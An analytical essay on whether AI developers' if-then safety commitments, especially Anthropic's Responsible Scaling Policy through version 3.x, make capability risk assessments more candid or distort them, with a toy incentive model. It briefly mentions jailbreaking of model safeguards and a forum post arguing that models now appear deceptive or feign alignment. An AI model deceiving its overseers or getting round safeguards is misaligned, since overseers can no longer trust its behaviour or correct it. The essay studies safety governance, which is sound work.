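# Do if-then safety commitments make AI risk assessments more candid?

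## What if-then commitments are and where judgement enters

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay training or release if they are not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies have made such promises in their published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The developer usually tests its own models and decides whether the "if" condition has been met, so the people who assess a model know which findings would require their employer to add safeguards or delay. That knowledge might make them more careful and more open about what they find, but it might also tempt them to conclude that the condition has not been met.

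The question became practical on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped an implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Writing in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gave several reasons for the change, including that the old policy had put "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessments.

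### One commitment, step by step

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer by Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the mechanism in detail using a single example. It starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. Few people know how to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. An AI model that could do the same would make that help available to anyone with access to it.

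The drafters derive a capability threshold from the threat model. This threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. In his example, a model reaches it if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person likely has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. Karnofsky left open how much damage counts as catastrophic. So people make judgements before there is a model to test, and they define the threshold by an outcome that everyone hopes never to observe.

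Someone then has to choose the tests. The most conclusive experiment would be to recruit people of the sort Karnofsky had in mind, give some of them the model, tell all of them to make and release the weapon, and compare the groups. Nobody can run that experiment, so assessors choose among substitutes. They can run a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, but this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, use the transcripts to see where novices get stuck, and build quick tests from that. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote.

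The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but passing does not show that a model would be useful. The choice of tests therefore limits what a developer can find. If it runs only the quick tests, it can show that a weak model is below the threshold but has little chance of showing that a strong one is above it.

Assessors must also decide how hard to draw out the model's abilities, which people in the field call elicitation. A model that looks harmless in testing may do much better with other prompts, further training or access to tools, and finding out takes skilled researchers with time to try. There is no natural point at which they have tried enough. (The opposite error also occurs: a model can score well because it saw similar questions in training and memorised the answers.)

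The next choice is the safety margin. Models improve between tests, so a developer can promise to act when tests suggest that a threshold is near, before the model has clearly crossed it. The developer then has to decide how near is near enough. The first version of Anthropic's RSP set a sixfold buffer for this and a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced both numbers in October 2024 with more general requirements, including that testers match the effort it expects from real adversaries. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That seems right to me, and it also means that the company now relies on judgement instead of a fixed number.

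Test results are often mixed. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

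In that zone, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rule-out finding is a conclusion that a model is below a threshold, and it requires more than a failure to show that the model is above it. From October 2024, the RSP required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Karnofsky had warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so someone still has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. A developer can also avoid making this finding with a precautionary designation, which means applying the safeguards of a higher risk level without concluding that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it first activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of safeguards against misuse and theft of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a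 model.

If the model is found to have crossed the threshold, the "then" half of the promise applies. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. "Reliably" and "highly unlikely" again require judgement. One method is to have a dedicated team attack the safeguards and to certify them only if the attackers fail, which again raises the question of how skilled the attackers were and how long they had. If the safeguards are missing or too weak, the developer should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought this would likely mean, in practice, pausing further development once warning signs appear.

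The trigger is the finding that obliges the developer to act. People who call triggers automatic are describing the consequence, since a developer that keeps its word must apply the safeguards or the delay once it has made the finding. The finding itself is never automatic, because it depends on all the choices above. A stricter consequence removes none of those choices and only raises the stakes for whoever makes them.

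### Four ways to fall short of candour

Candid assessors look for evidence of danger where it is likely to be, and they report what they found and how uncertain it is. They don't let the consequences influence the search or the report. They can fail in four ways, each of which leaves different traces.

The most obvious way for a risk assessment to lack candour is to state something false. Suppose a company runs the laboratory trial, novices with the model do far better than those without it, and the company reports no difference. Anyone with access to the data can show that the report is wrong.

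Shading is harder to catch. Assessors shade a report when they resolve doubts about evidence, test design or wording in favour of the convenient finding, without saying anything false. Suppose the trial was too small to settle anything. The company could write that it found no significant effect, or that the trial could not have detected a dangerous effect if there was one. Both statements are true, but they leave readers with very different impressions. A single such choice proves little, since someone might have made it for good reasons. An outsider would have to see many of these choices, along with the alternatives, to notice that they all favour the convenient finding.

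Assessors can also avoid doubtful evidence by not looking for it. They might skip a slow trial, give testers only a week, or never try the model with tools. Every sentence in the resulting report may still be accurate and well hedged. Readers need to know what the developer did not do to detect this, so the effort behind an assessment matters as much as its results. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists, among other relevant information, which groups carry out the evaluations, what resources they have and how many weeks or months they get.

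Quiet noncompliance means that a developer fails to do what its framework requires, or rewrites the requirement, without saying so plainly. It is a failure of candour because of the secrecy. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, and the results are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic disclosed these departures from the policy and judged that each posed minimal risk, a judgement that is harder to check than the list of departures.

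### From the first proposals to RSP 3.0

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case for them a week later. When Anthropic presented its policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, it credited the Center with first suggesting such policies. METR asked for five components: limits on capability, protections, evaluation, a planned response, and accountability. For accountability, it wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, or at least to notice if it was not. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient but hoped they would serve as practice for regulation.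 Assessors can also overstate risk, and METR worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

In 2026 Karnofsky called Anthropic's promise to pause "implied". The company had put it more strongly in 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, named "our commitment to pause the scaling" as perhaps the most notable aspect of Anthropic's policy.

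OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks, though they committed themselves to different degrees. As the Carnegie Endowment primer described them in 2024, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" on a tracked risk after mitigation, or further develop one that scored "critical". Google DeepMind named its thresholds but chose the safeguards case by case, so finding that a model had reached a threshold committed the company to less. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. By March 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with frameworks of this type.

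Most of the early thinking allowed for an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if competitors do not keep similar ones. METR said that a developer that carried on for this reason should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". Using the clause to avoid a pause therefore meant admitting danger publicly, or close to it. Anthropic's first RSP had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that under the second version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and would then press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, although many readers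 took it as binding and, in Williams and Freund's view, Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0 removed the promise to hold back training and release until adequate safeguards were in place. It also removed the series of safety levels that had set, at least in outline, what more capable future models would require. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply whatever its competitors do. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, keep an officer responsible for the policy, let staff report suspected violations anonymously, and commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

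Anthropic now presents the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. For each capability threshold, some of which it has redefined, it describes the kind of safety argument any frontier developer should make, and says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. It puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target.

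The addition that bears most directly on candour is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe the overall risk from its models. Anthropic promises to make these reports "direct, candid, and informative", to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms even if competitors' models are just as risky, and to explain why it went ahead. The company must still discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds, but crossing them does not require it to pause.

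Some triggers survive in a weaker form. If Anthropic finds that a model is "highly capable", an outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The same finding can still lead to a delay if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. The old policy made a promise with an exception for careless competitors. Under the new policy, the promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful. Anthropic judges whether either is true, and concedes that it often does so without enough information.

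Anthropic has revised the text several times since, though the July edition, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has the same main sections as 3.0. Version 3.1, of April 2026, spelled out that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It used that freedom in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of the next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the step in an essay. He called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security risk had prompted it.

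## The case that triggers make assessments more candid

In 2023, advocates of if-then commitments argued mainly that the commitments would reduce risk, and they addressed candour indirectly. A developer that has promised to act on a finding needs a reliable way to reach it. METR hoped that adopting a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would recognise when its models had become too dangerous to scale further. That hope rests on several claims about how assessors behave. Some depend on the trigger, while others would hold for any developer that tests its models and publishes the results.

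### How a trigger might help

A company that decides what counts as dangerous only after finishing a model will have a launch date in mind. If it writes the threshold down a year or two earlier, it doesn't yet know which models will cross it, and a strict threshold has little immediate effect on its business. It can still weaken the threshold later, but only by reinterpreting or rewriting published text. METR therefore asked developers to name the "specific observations" that would make further scaling unsafe, and not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. It also expected outsiders to compare companies' policies, which would make an unusually lenient threshold stand out.

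A slanted assessment is easier to detect when the threshold is exact. In its first RSP, Anthropic set one ASL-3 threshold at early signs of autonomous self-replication, which it defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks. If a model had scored 55% and Anthropic had placed it below the threshold, anyone with the scores could have pointed out the contradiction. Anthropic set another threshold at models that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky called this wording less specific than his own example. Honest assessors could disagree about what "substantially" means, so it would be hard to tell whether an assessor was slanting the result. It would have been harder still to hold Anthropic to its ASL-4 standards, which Williams and Freund point out it never clearly defined.

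A trigger also obliges a company to test its models. Finding out whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon is slow and expensive, and the answer doesn't help sell the model. But a developer that has promised to act on the answer can't know whether it is keeping its promise until it has run the tests. Karnofsky argued in the primer that such a promise also gives evaluation teams the specific goal of determining whether a model is close to one particular level of ability.

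An if-then commitment also gives the company a selfish reason to want accurate forecasts. If a model crosses a threshold unexpectedly, the company may have to stop while it finishes its safeguards, so it needs enough warning to hire people and build the safeguards in time. A promise only to test and publish would produce some of the same evidence, but it would give managers less reason to pay for expensive experiments. Under METR's version of the escape clause, a developer that carried on instead of pausing because of reckless competitors would still have to test rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

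Another argument is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on conditions for a pause. Karnofsky made it in *We're Not Ready* (2023), where he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at more than 10% if developers built it soon and on roughly the current path. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause backed by regulation. But he knew many people thought the risks were far-fetched, manageable, or less pressing than keeping the United States ahead. He expected that they could all support a pause under certain conditions, since sceptics would expect those conditions never to arise. METR called this "a pragmatic middle ground" in the first version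 of its introduction, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), but changed the phrase to "broad appeal" a month later, when it edited the page after feedback from readers.

This agreement could help candour because people reach it before the results come in. A sceptic who has already accepted what a dangerous result would look like will find it harder to explain one away, and the same goes for a worried person and a reassuring result. Assessors can then report on a particular model without having to win a general argument about AI. This requires clear results, and METR attached that condition itself: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Anthropic's biology results were ambiguous, so each side could interpret them in its own way. Karnofsky conceded in 2026 that METR's 2023 language had probably overstated how much the world would learn about risk from capability tests.

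Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, put more weight on urgency. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that even preliminary policies such as Anthropic's reduce risk, because they create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures come too late. He was writing about safeguards, but the urgency should extend to the evidence. Errors in a test result can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody has to act on it, but if the result can hold up a launch, the people waiting to launch will want to know how the testers got it, and the board may too. Karnofsky noted in the primer that two companies' policies discussed bringing the board or the wider staff into key decisions, which would make it more likely that someone noticed a lapse.

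But much of this scrutiny comes from people who prefer a particular answer. A product manager facing a delay has much more reason to look for flaws in a finding of danger than in a finding of safety. Attaching consequences to findings makes them more accurate only if someone else is just as keen to catch the dangers that testers missed.

Safety staff can challenge a risk assessment more easily if the company has set a trigger. An employee who thinks the tests were too easy can then point out that the company hasn't shown what it promised to show, instead of saying only that the model worries them. Even a colleague who doesn't share that worry has to answer the objection.

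Karnofsky described something similar in Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. This work needed help from teams with different managers, priorities and ideas of what was dangerous. He thought the RSP was effective mainly because staff understood that leaders had publicly declared a goal, and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance and perhaps have to justify themselves to someone more senior. That supports the argument for naming a threshold, but it also suggests that the threat of a pause mattered less than one might think. Staff can also check fairly directly whether a jailbreak works, and it is less clear that citing a public goal would help them much in an argument about how to interpret an ambiguous test.

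### The ASL-3 safeguards report

Karnofsky's most detailed example of better risk assessment under the old RSP is a report on safeguards. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed its protections met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found writing it useful in itself. Bringing together information from many parts of the company gave its writers a much better idea of where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument the rest depended on.

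The report continued to influence decisions after Anthropic published it. The company's classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, sometimes block harmless work, so some customers ask for exemptions. Engineers also sometimes want to change how the filters operate. According to Karnofsky, when staff discussed such changes, people often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update to the report. He liked this because it discouraged changes that would increase risk but didn't forbid any particular change.

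Most of the lasting benefit probably came from the duty to publish rather than from the trigger. If Anthropic had kept the trigger but published nothing, it would still have had to put the safeguards in place, and it might have written a memo for the board, but an engineer who wanted to loosen a filter would not have had to think about a public explanation. If the company had instead promised to publish regular accounts of its protections, without committing to pause, the engineer would have had much the same reason to hesitate as in Karnofsky's account.

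The trigger did explain why the report appeared when it did and why Anthropic had a specific claim to defend in it. The company had to show that its protections met the ASL-3 standard, which is harder than describing them in general terms. The old policy also set out what Anthropic would have to write at later thresholds. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 contains no such commitment, although Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. A company could keep such standards and written cases without promising to pause, but Anthropic dropped the promise to write the case along with the threshold that required it.

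Karnofsky also came to think that public reporting did not need the trigger. He expected the company to find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once certain conclusions no longer carried severe self-imposed consequences. His inside knowledge makes his evidence valuable, but he was defending a rewrite he had led. Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, so it could write the safeguards report without deciding whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. It learned where its protections were weak, which is different from telling the public that a model is dangerous. The example is therefore better evidence about how companies examine their safeguards than about how they report on capabilities.

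### Gradual drift

Chris Painter, METR's director, raised another concern when Anthropic released version 3.0. In comments to TIME that appear in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he welcomed the emphasis on transparent risk reporting and on roadmaps that outsiders can verify, but worried that the more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single change is large enough to cause alarm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as having a "binary trigger", which at least gave the company a definite point at which to raise the alarm. Without one, the danger could rise from model to model without anyone having to announce that it had become too great.

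Suppose that each new model is slightly more useful to someone trying to make a weapon than the one before. Each time, the assessors compare the model with its predecessor, find a modest increase in risk and judge the increase acceptable. After six models, the company may have accepted a level of risk that it would have refused in a single step. This can happen even if every report is accurate, so greater honesty from the assessors would not solve the problem. A fixed threshold would help, because they would have to measure every model against the same point.

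One way to look for drift is to ask what would have alarmed people in the past. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 that would require a pause if AI behaved in ways that looked deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned. It concludes that models have now met or nearly met all the conditions, so companies should pause. This is weak evidence, since anyone choosing the conditions today already knows what models have done. A real commitment from 2020 would be much more informative, which is a reason to write thresholds down early.

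Version 3.0 keeps some fixed points, since a patient reader could still compare what successive Risk Reports say about the thresholds, but there may no longer be an event that makes other people pay attention. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justifies releasing the model. The pause and the report could be equally candid, but a company that pauses gives up money and time, so outsiders have better reason to think it believes its own warning. Public alarm also affects candour, because alarmed people ask to see the evidence. If a company can report an unacceptable risk and continue as before, it may face fewer hard questions about how it reached that conclusion.

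How much Anthropic lost here depends on whether it would ever have paused. Williams and Freund thought this unlikely even under the old policy, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others. Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have the effect they describe. He expected the zone of ambiguity to last a long time, and thought a company that paused alone during it would look deluded and alarmist in the current political climate. His argument is about how the public would react, and it leaves Painter's concern about gradual drift largely unanswered.

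### What this view predicts

If triggers make assessments more candid, developers that have them should sometimes declare thresholds crossed even when doing so is expensive. Announcing that a model needs safeguards the company has already built is weak evidence of candor, because the company loses little by it. A finding that delayed a profitable launch or stopped a training run would be much stronger evidence. A precautionary designation is harder to interpret, since the company accepts the consequences of a crossed threshold without finding that the model crossed it.

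This view also predicts that findings will become vaguer once a developer drops its triggers. Its reports should contain fewer plain statements that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, and more descriptions of risk that are too general for any test result to contradict. The developer might also run fewer expensive experiments, because no decision would depend on them. If Painter's worry is justified, the models in successive reports should become more capable while the conclusions about risk barely change.

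Two patterns would be evidence against the view that triggers make assessments more candid. Developers with triggers might repeatedly report that their models are just below the thresholds whose consequences would hurt them most. Or a developer might become more direct about danger after removing the consequences of crossing a threshold. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because models are also becoming more capable over the same period, and a developer may acknowledge obvious danger whatever its policy.

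## The case that triggers distort assessments

Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's risk assessments while its models were approaching the thresholds with the harshest consequences, and he came to believe that those consequences were putting pressure on the assessments. He had started advising the company on its RSP about a year after it adopted the policy. In January 2025 he joined full-time to work mainly on the RSP, and a month later he began pushing for the rewrite that became version 3.0.

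When Karnofsky published his argument, he was defending a change he had wanted for a year. In its announcement, Anthropic gave ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company might be unable to meet alone as its reasons for the change. The account of how the old policy affected the people assessing risk comes mostly from Karnofsky.

### Two thresholds that could have stopped the company

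His argument concerns two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 until the rewrite. The first is CBRN-4, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach this threshold if it could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly as capable as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

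The second, AI R&D-5, used the same pace of AI progress that version 3.0 now uses to define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic measured that pace in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so fitting two years of that growth into one meant roughly a thousandfold increase.

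Both thresholds referred to ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had mostly left undefined. AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop a state-level adversary from stealing the model's weights. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protections against theft and misuse, and promised to explain them later. According to Karnofsky, people generally took this to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps stop those programmes from jailbreaking its models too.

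Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that it slowed down just as much. He thought a pause would do the company extreme damage. He also thought the public would gain little from it, because competitors would carry on and some would welcome the chance to catch up. If he was right, an assessor who declared either threshold crossed would have stalled the company with little benefit to the public.

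The policy was less definite than this suggests. Its explicit promise to pause training applied to ASL-3. For higher thresholds, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached those thresholds, so it would have to pause only if it then couldn't put the safeguards in place. The policy also described the safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", which is hard to reconcile with what Karnofsky wrote nine months later.

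To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that calls SL5, RAND's highest security level, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level down. The RAND report is relevant because Anthropic had warned that AI R&D-5 might require more than ASL-4, but it doesn't show that the minimum standard couldn't be met. Karnofsky's argument about candour, though, requires only that the assessors believed a pause would follow.

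### The pressure he reports

Karnofsky wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself and wished it weren't there.

When a critic took this as a sign that Anthropic couldn't govern itself, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and compared it to people's reluctance to admit they were wrong. On this account, assessors feel pressure even if nobody applies it, because they know what a certain conclusion would mean for their colleagues and their company, and few people would be unaffected by knowing that.

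His testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, since he was there and a senior employee's saying this about the company's risk assessments doesn't flatter the company. It's much weaker evidence about the pressure's effects, because he doesn't name an assessment that came out differently or a test that someone made easier. His denial is also hard to rely on. Someone who had skewed an assessment through a series of small, reasonable-looking choices might sincerely deny it.

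Karnofsky also thought that if Anthropic had produced its current Risk Reports under the old policy, their writers would constantly have had to argue either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the required standard. He said he would not have been excited to work on them under those conditions. He expected the new reports to be easier to write honestly because they only have to describe the level of risk, whereas a document meant to show that a company has met a standard has its conclusion decided in advance.

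### The grey zone

The pressure would matter less if the evidence were clear, because assessors would then have to say something false to reach the convenient conclusion. Karnofsky's argument depends on the "grey zone", which Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity", where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone for biological risk in May 2025 and was still in it more than nine months later.

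Other companies were in a similar position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had anticipated this in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, which says that there may be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still can't rule out the risk.

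The burden of proof is one reason the grey zone affects candour. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule worked reasonably well at ASL-3, because an assessor could say "we can't tell" and the company would apply safeguards it was able to implement.

The same rule applied to the next thresholds up. Whenever Anthropic moved a model to ASL-3, it also had to confirm that the model was sufficiently far from needing ASL-4. An honest "we can't tell" at that point could have stopped the company, so assessors would have felt pressure to claim more certainty than they had, well before any model had clearly crossed CBRN-4.

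The grey zone also makes a pause look less useful, and assessors have less reason to give a warning that they expect others to ignore. In 2023 Karnofsky imagined a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risks, but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks this was a mistake, because a company will probably come to believe that its systems are dangerous long before it can convince anyone else. Anthropic had likewise hoped that reaching its thresholds would help it rally other companies and governments, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

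This part of the argument seems sound to me, but it doesn't count against triggers in general. The distortion comes from combining ambiguous evidence, a rule that treats doubt as crossing the threshold, and a consequence the company can't bear. A developer could change any of the three, for example by keeping a severe consequence for a clear finding and attaching a milder one to doubt. That would reduce the pressure to rule out a crossing, but it would also give assessors a reason never to report a clear finding.

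### Targets a company can hit

Karnofsky thinks ambitious public goals work when a company can reach them. By analogy, he says he would run a 5K faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record. His example of a good target is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which was hard but turned out to be feasible. He thinks the targets attached to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were nowhere near feasible. He and others had derived them from what would make the risk low, and he had assumed that companies would push back on anything they couldn't do.

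When a safety target is impossible to meet, the finding that triggers it means something different to the people who make that finding. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, the finding committed its staff to a lot of work, but Anthropic says it could do that work alone and at reasonable cost. If Karnofsky is right, no amount of work would have met the ASL-4 targets in time. He felt that staff could only try long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. He says they no longer felt the urgency they had felt about ASL-3.

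Karnofsky also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may focus on meeting its letter and lose sight of its spirit. He describes a requirement at Anthropic that was ambiguous enough to allow this, though he doesn't give a case of it happening there. Some people at the company thought the ASL-3 security standard meant that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them. Others thought it asked for much less. Karnofsky considered the first goal unrealistic in the time available and the second not very ambitious.

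In version 2.2, Anthropic adopted the reading that was easier to meet. It promised protection against employees without access to the systems that process model weights, but excluded those who had access or could request it. The decision may have been sensible, and Anthropic published it, but it shows that a company under pressure can adjust the requirement as well as the finding. Anthropic said it could have done the same with ASL-4 by defining safeguards that were easy to meet, but chose not to because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

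Karnofsky sees a difficulty with keeping triggers and attaching achievable consequences to them, even though ASL-3 was part of a trigger and its protections against jailbreaks are his main success story. The achievable safeguards may not be enough to keep the risk low, and if a company promises only what it can do, its policy no longer includes what safety would require. Version 3.0 therefore lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. An assessor can then report that Anthropic falls short of the recommendations without obliging the company to stop.

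### Escape clauses reward understatement

The old policy's escape clause, in a footnote, offered a way to avoid a pause if a competitor was careless. It let Anthropic lower its own requirements on the grounds that the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

Williams and Freund point out that relying on such a clause creates a perverse incentive to argue that the extra risk is small even when it isn't. Karnofsky describes a different distortion, in which an assessor under pressure from a trigger wants to find that the model isn't dangerous. Once the company has decided to use the escape clause, the assessor can admit that the model is dangerous, and may even benefit from describing competitors' models as equally dangerous, but needs to find that releasing one more adds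 little risk. The extra risk may be even harder to assess honestly than the danger of the model itself, because a developer knows little about its competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally.

Karnofsky also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He expected that if a company invoked it in the grey zone, people would conclude only that the company could scrap its commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. The clause would then have been a poor way to relieve the pressure on assessors, because Anthropic would have lost credibility by using it without getting the public response METR had hoped for.

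OpenAI has a similar provision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it. It applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two risk levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this provision, its internal safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a release is safe enough. So OpenAI's assessors can also make a release easier to justify by finding that this existing risk is high.

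Dropping the pause doesn't remove this incentive. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company can still justify going ahead with a high-risk model partly by arguing that competitors' models already pose much of the risk. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must approve the report. These checks make it harder for the company to understate the risk its model adds, but it still has a reason to, and Williams and Freund's objection to the old escape clause applies here too.

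### A small model of the incentive

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates when removing a trigger would help. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability q that a model has crossed a threshold. The assessor can report this or shade the report so that the model appears to be below the threshold. If the model has crossed it, outsiders will discover the shading with probability p, and the company will then suffer a loss L. The expected loss from shading is therefore q × p × L. Candour leads to two other losses. T is the loss from doing what the trigger requires, and R is the commercial harm that any alarming finding would cause, for instance through worried customers or new regulation. Candour is better for the company when q × p × L is greater than T + R.

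Let q be 0.6 and L be 400, and vary the rest:

| Chance of exposure (p) | Trigger cost (T) | Other commercial harm (R) | Cost of shading | Cost of candour | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 24 | 100 | Shading |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 24 | 10 | Candour |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 30 | Shading |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 120 | 100 | Candour |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 120 | Neither |

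The first two rows are Karnofsky's argument. With the trigger, candour costs far more than shading, and removing the trigger is enough to make candour cost less. In the third row, an alarming finding does more commercial harm, and shading costs less even without a trigger, which is roughly what his critics expect. The last two rows keep the trigger and make exposure much more likely. Candour then costs less when R is 10. When R is 30, the two costs are equal, so any further increase in the chance of exposure would make candour cost less.

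The grey zone strengthens the incentive to shade in two ways. Outsiders can rarely prove that an ambiguous result was shaded, so p is low. And when the assessor is less sure that the model has crossed the threshold, q is lower too, but under a rule that treats doubt as a crossing, the company still bears the whole of T. If q is 0.2, T is 90 and R is 10, the company expects to lose 100 by being candid and only 40 by shading, even when the chance of exposure is 0.5. A severe trigger therefore most discourages assessors from admitting doubt, which is often the most useful thing they could report.

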